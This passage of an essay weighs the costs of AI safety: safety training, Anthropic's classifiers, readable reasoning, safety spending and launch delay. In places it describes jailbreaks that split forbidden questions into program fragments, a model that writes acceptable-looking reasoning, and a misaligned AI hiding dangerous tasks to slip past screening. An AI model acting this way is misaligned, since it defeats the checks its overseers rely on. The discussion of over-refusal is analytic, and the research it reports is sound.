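In an early case of lost performance, OpenAI mixed general pretraining into InstructGPT's alignment stage so that the model would keep its existing skills. Sun and colleagues note that this can reduce the loss but uses more computation and gives developers more settings to tune. The method therefore replaces part of the performance tax with a development tax.

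Later work has examined reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Huang and colleagues (2025) used "safety tax" narrowly to mean the reasoning ability that a model loses in safety training. Several research groups have since tried to remove this loss by changing the training.

Sun and colleagues tested a method that removes the part of each safety adjustment that would interfere with general skills. On two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, adding the method to the same safety training raised the average gain from 34% to 43% on one and from 20% to 33% on the other. These averages appear to combine four tests of safety with six of general ability, so a model could score a higher average gain while losing general ability. The averages therefore don't show how much the method reduced the loss of general ability caused by safety training.

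*SAVeR²*, by a different group (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), claims to have effectively eliminated the tax on reasoning in models of 1.5 to 671 billion parameters. Its method also removes part of a safety adjustment, but only when the adjustment conflicts with one that would improve reasoning. The mathematical guarantee is approximate and holds best when the steps are small.

Their claim also depends on the baseline. They define the overall tax as the drop from the model's score before safety training, and count it as zero if the score ends no lower. But they also train the model on mathematics and programming alongside the safety training. Suppose that the mathematics and programming training alone would have raised a score from 60 to 70, but adding safety training means it reaches only 62. By their definition the tax is zero, even though safety training lowered the final score by 8 points.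 They do make the fairer comparison for a single training step, using an update that improves reasoning alone.

*Alignment Pretraining* describes a cleaner experiment. The researchers trained models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (small by current standards), and varied only the text about AI. They then gave each model a large set of short scenarios in which it had to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. The model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. When synthetic documents about well-behaved AI made up about 1% of the training text, the rate fell to 9%. On scenarios for which the researchers had written no documents, it fell from 40% to 6%.

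*Alignment Pretraining* reports that adding its documents to the training data lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability by no more than 4 percentage points. Adding them only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit, so a developer could apply the method late without restarting training. This is a small loss in ability for a large change in behaviour. However, the tests of behaviour only had the model pick one of two written options, which is weak evidence of how a far more capable model would act when working alone for days.

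General benchmarks also miss part of the cost, because ordinary test questions rarely trigger a model's safety training. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) instead used harmless questions that look dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. It compared answers from four openly available models with answers from copies altered to remove the tendency to refuse, and another AI model judged which answer was more helpful. The paper measured the cost of safety training as the share of comparisons that the altered copy won.

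In 1,800 comparisons across English and five other languages, the cost was usually higher outside English. One model seemed to be an exception in some languages, but only because its safety training hardly worked in them. On two of the three question sets, refusals explained little of the cost, because the aligned models answered but gave less usable detail. A developer who counted only refusals would therefore underestimate what its users lose. The win rate measures how often an answer is worse, but not by how much.

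### Computing power and wrongful refusals

Developers also put safeguards around a model. These leave its abilities intact but use computing power and block some harmless requests. Anthropic has published detailed figures for its Constitutional Classifiers. The classifiers are separate, usually smaller models that check a user's requests and the main model's answers, and stop any exchange that seems to help with a dangerous weapon. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a written "constitution" of permitted and forbidden subjects.

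*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that put robustness first. In more than 3,000 estimated hours of attempts, outside testers failed to find a universal jailbreak, a way of asking that gets detailed answers to most of the dangerous questions in a field. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, too much for any commercial product.

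An improved version added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and 0.38 percentage points to its refusal rate, a figure based on only about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations. It blocked over 95% of a set of test attacks, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers, though Anthropic later acknowledged that a bug bounty programme had turned up one universal jailbreak. The drop in refusals since the prototype overstates the improvement, because these classifiers guarded only against chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's wider rules, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it wrongly refused about 1.7% of traffic.

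In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced the computation needed to detect harmful exchanges by reusing the main model's internal calculations. As the model writes, a simple formula called a linear probe uses these calculations to estimate whether the exchange is harmful. For one open model, they calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations for each token (a word or part of a word), while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. Only the exchanges the probe flags, about 5.5% of traffic, go on to a full classifier.

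They compared four designs, with the computing cost of the earlier one set at 100:

| Design | Computing cost | Serious flaws found per million attempts | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, checking requests and answers separately | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then an expensive one if needed | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
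| Probe, then probe and classifier if needed | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is a share of the earlier classifiers' cost, not the main model's. If those classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running a model, the newest ones would add roughly 0.8%. This estimate is rough because the researchers tested somewhat different classifiers on different models.

On a like-for-like basis, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% in Cunningham and colleagues' own test of the earlier design to 0.05%. Their headline comparison is with the 0.38% of 2025, which makes the fall look sevenfold. The evidence on robustness is thin, since the last row of the table rests on one serious flaw in about 198,000 attempts. Even so, the computation required fell by more than 90% with no sign that protection got worse.

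Refusals can rise again when a more capable model arrives. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it deliberately set its classifiers to trigger on requests that were probably harmless, and made this safety margin much larger than at any earlier launch. Anthropic can pass a blocked request to its next-most-capable model, so users often get a weaker answer instead of a refusal. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes an early company figure that more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch.

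Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) later announced an update that reduced switches after biology questions by about 85% in the company's tests. The next version, Fable 5.1, was more capable at cyber operations, and Anthropic again chose a wide safety margin. Anthropic says the new safeguards wrongly block fewer requests than Fable 5's did at launch, but trigger more readily than those of its Opus 5 model.

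One session in twenty is not comparable with one query in 2,000, because a session can contain many queries and a weaker answer is a smaller loss to the user than a refusal. But the sequence resembles Cotton-Barratt's peak on a small scale, because a jump in capability raised the cost and later work reduced it. Much of this cost was also a choice, since Anthropic could have moved to a different contour by setting a narrower margin at once and accepting more risk.

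Safeguards of this kind also make the performance tax harder to measure. Independent testers triggered Fable 5's classifiers when they tried to evaluate it. The Batch's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* points out that a score obtained without the classifiers is for a model the public can't use, and that one obtained with them may be out of date as soon as Anthropic adjusts them.

### The cost of readable reasoning

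When a model writes out its reasoning, a developer can check the text for signs of deception or misuse. Keeping the text readable may limit the model's performance, because the developer might have to give up training that raises scores but turns the reasoning into a shorthand nobody can follow. There is no agreed figure yet for the size of this effect. To measure it, researchers would need to train two versions of the same model, one with the restriction and one without it, and compare how much computation each needs to reach the same score.

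Some methods that preserve performance may also make a model's written reasoning less informative, a loss that mathematics and programming tests would not reveal. *SAVeR²* gives a model part of its reward for reasoning that checks a request for bad intent and contains nothing malicious, because a model can refuse in its final answer and still spell out dangerous details in its reasoning. But a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to write acceptable reasoning regardless of what it goes on to do.

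Even readable reasoning may be inaccurate. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* reports that a model's written reasoning can contain hallucinations, which are plausible statements that do not fit the facts or the question. A developer could make the sacrifices needed to keep the reasoning readable and still not learn how the model reached its answer.

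### Confining costly safeguards to dangerous tasks

Few developers could afford a safeguard that made every task ten times as expensive. Gooen (2026), in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, argues that they may not have to, because most tasks carry no risk of catastrophe. If all tasks cost the same to begin with, and a share f of them then costs m times as much, the total cost rises by

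f(m − 1).

If 1% of tasks cost ten times as much, the total cost rises by 9% (0.01 × 9). In Gooen's example, 0.1% of actions cost a hundred times as much, which raises the total by about 10%.

The extra money could buy more checking of the system as it works, or a separate model designed to be transparent and reliable. Developers would first have to find the dangerous tasks, and Gooen thinks some are obvious. For example, work on building frontier AI models is critical, and moving a large company's database is riskier than moving a small local one. Developers can also arrange the work so that the dangerous steps pass through a few well-guarded points. Companies already do this with money by giving a few trusted employees access to the bank account and making everyone else send them a request.

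Anthropic's newest classifiers use a probe to select the 5.5% of traffic that gets a more expensive check. The selection is imprecise, since the probe passes on about 110 queries for every one that the system finally refuses. This hardly matters when the second check is cheap, but if it made each of those queries cost 100 times as much to serve, the total cost would rise by more than 500% (0.055 × 99).

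The accuracy of the screening therefore matters as much as the price of the safeguard. Suppose that 1% of tasks are dangerous, and that a screen catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. It then flags 5.85% of all tasks. If the safeguard makes each flagged task ten times as expensive, the total cost rises by about 53%, compared with 9% under a perfect screen, and a tenth of the dangerous tasks still run without the safeguard.

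The argument fails if nobody can identify the dangerous tasks beforehand, because the developer then has to either protect every task, at an extra cost of 900% in this example, or leave some dangerous ones unprotected. Gooen accepts that risk might be spread too widely to isolate, though he doubts that it is.

People who want dangerous help also have a reason to make their requests look ordinary. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who broke a forbidden question into pieces, scattered the pieces through a computer program and told the model to put them back together. Such tricks can also make the model's answers worse. In a test on graduate-level science questions, one attack of this type reduced the model's accuracy from 74% to 32%, and another reduced it to 49%. A misaligned AI that wanted to hide a dangerous task among harmless ones might lose less accuracy, because it wouldn't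 have to confuse itself to get past the screen.

### Systems more capable than their overseers

All these figures come from tests that people, or AI models they trusted, could grade. Sharma and colleagues could compare a jailbroken answer with one from an unguarded model, and *Alignment Pretraining* tested models on a choice between two options, one of them known to be aligned. Overseers will have no known answers to check against when a system works on problems they don't understand. They might put the system through safety training, see no loss on any benchmark and still be unable to tell whether the training had worked.

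Aligning such a system could involve costs that none of these measurements include. Overseers might need several AI systems to check one another's work, or slower methods that let a person follow every step. They might also need years of research before they could trust either. We can infer little about these costs from the low cost of a filter that blocks questions about weapons, because the filter stops people from misusing a model, while these overseers would need protection from the model itself, which might understand their checks better than they do.

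The existing measurements therefore fit both an alignment tax that stays at a few per cent and one that reaches a thousand times the spending on capability. More spending might not resolve this uncertainty. Cotton-Barratt warns that the risk contours may stay far apart even after people have spent the money, if the results do not reveal whether they have solved the problem. A society would then have to decide how much to spend without knowing how much the spending would improve safety.

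## How much should a society be willing to spend?

Governments already put a price on lowering the risk of death when they set rules for roads, air quality or workplaces. Several economists have applied the same price to AI and concluded that society should spend far more on safety than it does. The price is fairly well established, but safety productivity, meaning how much a given amount of safety work lowers the probability of catastrophe, is less certain.

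### The value of a statistical life

Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $100 for a measure that lowers their own chance of dying by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and the measure would prevent one death on average. Economists call this $10 million the value of a statistical life. It is a rate of exchange between money and small risks, and does not mean that anyone would agree to die for $10 million.

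The Stanford economist Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that American agencies value a life at about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, more than a year's output per person (about $85,000). The sum is so large because it reflects the value of all the years a person has left. If the danger is 10 to 20 years away, people can spread the payment over that time, and Jones puts the cost at 5–10% of income a year.

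Jones considers 1% a fairly conservative figure for the risk from AI. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Lashkari warns in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* that overconfidence and question framing can bias such answers.

Jones also compares the risk from AI with Covid-19. The United States gave up nearly 4% of its gross domestic product in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%, so a larger risk from AI might justify at least as much. The comparison is loose, and Jones accepts that 4% may not have been the right amount. Covid killed 1.3 million Americans despite the precautions, and to judge whether the precautions were worth it, we would need to know how many more people would have died without them. Lashkari adds that the deaths and the costs were much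 clearer for Covid than for AI.

Pandemic measures and AI safety also differ in who benefits. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, points out that people who stayed at home during the pandemic mainly protected themselves, and that a government could give its own citizens the first vaccines. By contrast, a country that prevents human extinction also protects every country that paid nothing.

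### Jones's choice between consumption and safety

Jones models society as one representative person who divides an income y between consumption c and safety spending x. After a period of T years, a single catastrophe kills everyone with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. He assumes that society will develop AI, having asked in an earlier paper whether it should. The rest of life is worth V to a survivor, and a factor β discounts it because it comes later. The person chooses x to maximise

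u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV, where c + x = y.

The function u converts consumption into well-being, and each extra dollar adds less well-being than the one before. The best choice satisfies the first-order condition

u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV.

The left side is the well-being lost by consuming one dollar less. The right side is how much that dollar reduces the probability of catastrophe when spent on safety, multiplied by the value of surviving. If the right side is larger, the person should move another dollar from consumption to safety.

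Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c)c gives

s/(1 − s) = η × δ(x) × βV/(u′(c)c),

where s is the share of income spent on safety. The factor η is the effectiveness of spending: the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The other two factors are the size of the risk and the value of remaining life, measured in years of consumption.

Jones first tries cautious values: an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1%, and a life worth 180 years of consumption, since $10 million is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. The product is 1.8%, so society should spend almost 1.8% of GDP. Some evidence supports the value of life, and at least a survey supports the risk, but Jones supports the effectiveness figure only by calling it plausible.

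For a more exact answer he needs a formula for how spending reduces risk. With the population set to 1, it is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx).

Here δ₀ is the risk with no safety spending, and φ is the fraction of it that spending can remove. Each extra dollar removes the same percentage of the remaining removable risk, as in the simplest derivation of Gordon and Loeb's 37% bound. Jones sets α using ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if society spent a whole year's GDP on safety. This gives α = −T ln(1 − ξ), or roughly ξT.

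In his baseline, the risk is 1%, half of it can be removed, and the danger is ten years away. He sets ξ at 0.5. According to his later slides, this means that spending a year's GDP would cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%. He also reduces the value of life to about 120 years of consumption, because the survivors will be ten years older and the benefit comes later. The best amount to spend is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years.

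| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
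| Danger is 5 years away | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Danger is 20 years away | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

More productive safety work raises the best share to spend, but only up to a point. When ξ is 0.8, society should spend less than in the baseline because a smaller sum is enough, as in Gordon and Loeb's model. Only the last row includes any weight for people not yet born.

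### When the best amount is zero

Jones also gives an approximation that shows what drives the result:

s ≈ WTP − 1/(ξT).

WTP is willingness to pay, the most that society would give to eliminate all the removable risk, as a fraction of a year's GDP. In the baseline, WTP is 0.5 × 1% × 120 = 0.6 and the second term is 1/(0.5 × 10) = 0.2, so the approximation gives 40% of GDP. This is far above the exact answer of 15.8% because it ignores two effects of heavy spending: each further dollar of consumption given up hurts more, and each further dollar spent removes less risk. The approximation is more accurate when spending is lower. With an initial risk of 0.5%, it gives 10%, close to the exact 8.3%.

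The second term grows as safety work becomes less productive. If ξ is 0.1, it is about 1, which exceeds the willingness to pay of 0.6, so society should spend nothing. In general, the best amount is zero when

ξT × WTP < 1.

The left side is 3 in the baseline and falls to 0.3 if the initial risk is only 0.1%. If spending can't remove any of the risk, willingness to pay is zero whatever the value of ξ.

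In Jones's model, the optimal amount of spending falls to zero abruptly. It is 7.2% of GDP if spending a full year's GDP on safety would remove a fifth of the removable risk, but zero if that spending would remove only a seventh. Nobody can estimate the productivity of AI safety work precisely enough to distinguish these two cases.

The abrupt fall also depends on the formula's assumption that all safety work is equally good apart from its diminishing returns. Real measures vary widely in cost. By the rough estimate given earlier, Anthropic's newest classifiers add less than 1% to the cost of running a model. A society could sensibly buy cheap measures like these even if a typical safety project were a waste of money.

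### Ten years of costs

The baseline result is hard to reconcile with the value of life on which Jones bases it. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years comes to 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per person. That spending lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, people would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk, so this reduction is worth only about $33,000 to each of them.

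The discrepancy seems to come from the length of the period. The formula for risk credits society with ten years of safety spending, but the quantity being maximised subtracts only one year's worth of lost consumption. Counting the cost in all ten years changes the condition for spending nothing to

ξ × WTP < 1.

The left side is then 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so with Jones's own baseline values the best amount is zero.

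Safety spending could still be worthwhile after this correction, because the baseline productivity was a guess. If safety work were ten times as productive as assumed, optimal spending in the corrected model would be about 2% of GDP a year, which would remove roughly three-quarters of the removable risk within the decade.

A break-even calculation is more useful because it doesn't require a guess about productivity. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones suggested spending at least 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. That is about $900 per American each year, or $9,000 over a decade. If a life is valued at $10 million, the spending is worthwhile if it lowers each person's risk of death by at least 0.09 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.91%. The $100 billion a year that Jones calls "straightforward to justify" would have to lower the risk by about 0.03 percentage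 points. To judge whether either amount would achieve this, a government needs to know what safety researchers could do with the money.

### Averaging over the unknowns

Jones deals with the uncertainty by solving his model 10 million times with randomly chosen values, a technique known as Monte Carlo simulation. He draws every value within these ranges with equal probability:

| Quantity | Range |
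|---|---|
| Risk without safety spending | 0–2% |
| Fraction of the risk that money can remove | 0–100% |
| Fraction of removable risk that a year's GDP removes (ξ) | 0–99% |
| Value of a life | $5–15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives | 5–20 |

The best share of GDP to spend on AI safety averages 8.1% across the simulations. It is zero in about a third of them and at least 1% in 65%. If the initial risk can be as high as 10%, the average rises to 20.7%.

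These figures have the same problem with ten years of costs as the baseline, and correcting it would reduce many of the positive results to zero. They also depend heavily on the range for ξ. About half the simulations assume that spending a year's GDP would remove more than half the removable risk, and Jones has no data to support that assumption. A society must also choose how much to spend before it knows which values are true, and the best amount for it may differ from the average of the best amounts across simulations.

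Lashkari suggests two other ways to treat the uncertainty. A planner who dislikes unknown probabilities could choose the policy that does best under the worst plausible estimate of the risk, which would usually mean spending more. Society could also learn about the danger as AI develops and adjust its spending, whereas in Jones's model it chooses how much to spend only once.

Safety spending could even increase the risk. A commenter on the EA Forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) asked how much risk reduction a dollar was supposed to buy, and added that many people who work to reduce AI risk accuse others in the field of having increased it. Jones's ranges include the possibility that spending has no effect, but not that it does harm.

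### The price of complete safety

Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask in *The Economics of p(doom)* how much consumption society would give up every year, forever, to replace a risky future with a safe one. They imagine that AI becomes able to do all economically valuable work better than people and takes over the main decisions. The economy then grows 5% to 40% a year. If the AI's goals conflict with human well-being from the start, everyone dies immediately. If its goals are good at first but it can't correct them later, extinction follows after 50 years.

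If each of these failures has a 1% probability, the total risk is just under 2%. Growiec and Prettner find that a planner acting for society would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to remove this risk. The planner would give up 87.5% to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction in an economy growing by 30% a year.

Both results assume that well-being keeps rising without limit as people get richer, which makes a risky but very rich future attractive. Growiec and Prettner think it is more realistic to assume that extra wealth eventually adds almost nothing to well-being. With that assumption, the planner would give up nearly all consumption to avoid extinction, and would often prefer not to build the AI. In their main case, the highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction falls from 45% under the first assumption to 0.28% under the second.

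Giving up a tenth of consumption is a smaller sacrifice in the world Growiec and Prettner model than in ours. If consumption grows by 30% a year, people who give up a tenth of it reach each standard of living only about four months later than they otherwise would. Growiec and Prettner also value life more highly than Jones does. Their results imply that a year of life is initially worth nearly 11 years of consumption, whereas Jones's 180 years of consumption, spread over about 40 remaining years of life, comes to only 4.5 years of consumption per year of life. With Jones's value, their lowest estimate for the 2% risk would fall from 12% of consumption to about 6%.

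A larger problem is that the planner is paying to eliminate the risk entirely. Growiec and Prettner have no equivalent of Jones's ξ, so they calculate what a complete solution would be worth without asking whether money could produce one. They conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal", but this follows only if extra spending would remove a substantial part of the risk.

### Counting only people alive today

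Some advocates of spending on AI safety appeal to the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* argues that democratic governments can't base policy on this appeal. A government that let the loss of future generations outweigh everything else would have to demand extreme sacrifices from people today for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction, and most voters would refuse. Shulman and Thornley also argue that the appeal is unnecessary, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports spending much more than governments do now, even if future generations count for nothing.

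Shulman and Thornley begin with published estimates for the next 100 years: a 10% risk of catastrophe from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war. If the three are independent, the combined risk is

1 − 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 17%.

Spread evenly over the century, this is about 1.85% per decade. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, out of a population of up to 9 billion, so each person's risk of dying in one is at least five-ninths of 1.85%. After allowing for people who will die of other causes first, they put the average American's risk over the next decade at about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

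AI alone accounts for nearly 0.6% by the same calculation. Shulman and Thornley accept that the danger may be lower this decade than in later ones, and call the AI estimates the most speculative of the three.

They then consider particular measures that governments could buy, including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines and safer laboratories to guard against pandemics. Judging each measure separately is sounder than guessing how productive all safety spending would be, because a government can buy the good measures and refuse the rest. For AI, though, it is easier to find out what a safeguard costs than how far it lowers the chance of catastrophe.

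### Small risks and extinction

All these calculations assume that extinction is as bad as the sum of everyone's individual deaths. The value of a statistical life is estimated from people's choices about small risks to themselves, in a world that will carry on without them. They may feel differently about an event that leaves no survivors.

Chevalier tests the assumption against spending on asteroid defence, which also protects the whole world from a small chance of disaster. She estimates that the United States has spent at most $3 billion on it since 2015. That spending has reduced the chance that an asteroid would wipe out the American population over ten years by about 12 in a million. With 340 million people, this saves about 4,000 lives on average, at roughly $0.75 million each, which is a tenth of the $7.5 million Jones uses for a life ten years from now.

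Americans may therefore value protection from extinction at much less than the combined value of their individual lives. Chevalier suggests other explanations. The public may find very small probabilities hard to judge, and countries may hope that others will pay. The budget may also be a poor guide to what people want, since only 9% of Americans in a 2023 survey thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence.

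The error could also be in the opposite direction, since HSE gives extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once, and most people care to some extent about what happens after their own deaths. But at the lower figure of $0.75 million a life, spending $100 billion a year for a decade would have to lower the risk by about 0.4 percentage points to be worthwhile, over ten times the reduction needed at $10 million. Spending 1% of GDP would not be worthwhile at the lower figure even if it eliminated a 1% risk.

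### Current spending and how fast it could grow

Recent figures for safety spending are incomplete. *AI safety funder bulletin* collects the amounts philanthropic funders have announced. The total on the website of Longview, which directs donors' money, rose from $89 million to $266 million in half a year. That suggests about $350 million for the full year. Macroscopic plans to give $100 million and SFF $20–40 million. Together, the three come to nearly $500 million a year, though some of the money may go to other causes.

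*A genealogy of AI safety* reports that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, as half a dozen national institutes began funding research. If government still provides more than philanthropy, total spending outside the AI companies is probably at least $1 billion a year, or about 0.003% of American GDP. The companies' own safety work would add to this, but even a total ten times as large would be only 0.03%. By comparison, Lashkari puts American spending on climate change at 0.6–1.2% of GDP.

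If Americans paid the whole $1 billion, each would pay about $3 a year. At $10 million a life, a decade of this spending would break even if it lowered each person's risk of death by 3 in a million. Ten times as much spending would need a reduction of 3 in 100,000, or 4 in 10,000 at Chevalier's lower value of life. These reductions are small if the risk is anywhere near 1%. They support a severalfold increase much more strongly than Jones's simulations support spending 8% of GDP.

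A rapid increase in spending could still waste a lot of money. Growiec and Prettner cite one estimate that only about 400 people worldwide worked on AI alignment in 2022. At $1 million per researcher, $100 billion a year would pay for 100,000 of them. Until universities and companies had trained that many, much of the money would go to higher salaries and weaker projects. Funders could buy computing power more quickly, but it would help only if researchers had worthwhile experiments to run.

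More money also does not reliably bring more research. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds that the two almost never arrive together. Research on how AI models work internally attracted about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. Jones's model leaves out these delays, because in it a dollar spent in the first year does as much good as a dollar spent in the tenth.

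Besides funding research, a society can give up some economic benefits for safety. Most of the 4% of GDP in Jones's Covid example was economic activity that people gave up, not money that someone had to find a way to spend. Holding back AI systems would likewise mean giving up some of their benefits, but it could begin before there were enough researchers to spend $100 billion well.

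## How much delay is worth accepting?

When a society holds an AI system back to make it safer, the alignment tax is the delay, and some people die before the system's benefits arrive. But the risk should be lower when developers launch it.

Whether delay is worthwhile depends partly on whose lives count. On an impersonal view, everyone who might ever live counts, so human extinction is terrible mainly because it prevents an enormous number of future lives. A person-affecting view includes only people who already exist. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has worked from both views and reached very different answers about how long to delay.

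### Counting everyone who might live

Bostrom took the impersonal view in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he recalls that paper's conclusion that even very long delays in technology can be the best choice if they lower existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential.

If a successful future would last a billion years, all equally valuable, then a year's delay loses a billionth of its value, while cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves a hundredth of it. That cut is therefore worth a delay of up to ten million years. Real delays last years or decades, so on this view almost any delay that makes AI noticeably safer is worth accepting.

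The argument holds only if the future will be very long, which requires the danger to pass eventually. If humanity faced a 0.1% risk of extinction every year forever, it could expect to last about 1,000 years, and reducing the risk from AI by one percentage point would be worth a delay of only about ten years. The philosopher David Thorstad has challenged the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. According to Harris's *Summary* of his paper, Thorstad finds that the case for reducing the risk is stronger when the risk is lower. If the risks are severe, he thinks reducing them is important but not overwhelmingly so.

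### Binder's rule

Waiting is also dangerous, because a pandemic or a nuclear war could destroy humanity before anyone launches a safe AI. A superintelligence might protect people from such disasters. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) presents a minimal model of the choice between launching an AI and waiting.

Let h be the background hazard, the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys humanity. Let a(t) be the probability that an AI launched in year t is safe. Humanity has to survive until the launch and then have the launch succeed, so its chance of a good outcome is

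e^(−ht) × a(t).

This is greatest when

a′(t)/a(t) = h.

The left side is the proportional rate at which waiting improves the chance of a safe launch. Developers should wait while this rate exceeds the background hazard, and launch once it falls to that level.

The estimates used earlier for the next century, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war, give a background hazard of about 0.08% a year. Suppose that launching today would carry a 20% risk of extinction, and that safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The first year of waiting raises the chance of success from 80% to 82%, a proportional gain of 2.5%, which is about thirty times the background hazard. By Binder's rule, developers should wait about 31 years, by which time the risk from launching would be below 1%.

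*How do AI timelines affect existential risk* offers a rougher test, under which delay tends to reduce total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all other existential risks combined. But if nobody could make AI any safer, waiting would only add to the danger, however risky the launch.

### The 97 percent cut-off

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom takes the person-affecting view and asks what would give people alive today the longest life expectancy. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die without a great medical advance.

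He assumes that the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, he assumes that medicine will hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old today, about 0.07% a year. Someone who faced that rate indefinitely would live about 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400, more years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

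which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average remaining life, the cut-off would fall to 33%. It would rise to 67% if life after the launch were also twice as good.

The 97% cut-off comes from comparing launching now with never launching, so it does not justify launching at such a risk if waiting would reduce it. At a risk of 95%, launching now gives an expected 70 years of life, compared with 40 for never launching. But if safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, waiting about 15 years before launching gives nearly 790.

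### Waiting for safety to improve

Bostrom's next model includes this option. The death rate is m₀ = 1/40 a year before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The risk of launching starts at p₀ and falls continuously at rate r. Expected remaining life is then

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t)(1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁.

The first term is the life people can expect before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see it, times the chance that it succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero gives a simple rule: launch once the risk has fallen to

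(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If the risk is already lower than this, launching at once is best under the model. The table gives some of Bostrom's results for the case where a year of life is equally valuable whenever it comes.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% | Initial risk 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now | never |
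| 0.1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now | 58.1 years |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The delay worth accepting is shorter when safety progress is either very slow or very fast. If the initial risk is 50% and safety work removes 1% of it each year, a year's wait cuts the risk only to 49.5%, while about 2.5% of the people now alive die. Waiting therefore lowers the average person's chance of reaching the long life from 50% to 49.3%. If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, the same wait raises that chance to 53.6%.

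If the risk falls by 50% a year, it reaches about 3.4% in just under four years. Another year of delay would remove only 1.7 percentage points more, which is too little to make up for the deaths during that year. The longest delays are worth accepting at intermediate rates of progress, which are fast enough to justify waiting but too slow to reduce the risk quickly.

In the model, never launching is the best choice when the risk is above the 97% cut-off and safety work achieves nothing. At 99%, launching gives an expected 14 years of life instead of 40, and no later date is any better. Even a little progress changes this result. If safety work lowers the risk by 0.1% a year, the best choice is to launch after 58 years. Fewer than a quarter of the people now alive would still be living by then, and they would face a 93% risk of death.

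Bostrom's rule is nearly the same as Binder's. The main difference is what people lose by waiting. Each year of delay carries a 2.5% chance of one's own death in Bostrom's model and, in the Binder example above, a 0.08% chance that everyone dies. Because of this difference, if the initial risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is eight months in Bostrom's model and about 31 years in Binder's.

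People alive today would also disagree among themselves. With an initial risk of 50% and the same rate of progress, Bostrom's formula implies that someone with ten years left should want a launch within four months, while someone with 60 years left should prefer to wait almost 13 years. Bostrom adds that giving extra weight to the worst off usually favours an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

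### Discounting distant years

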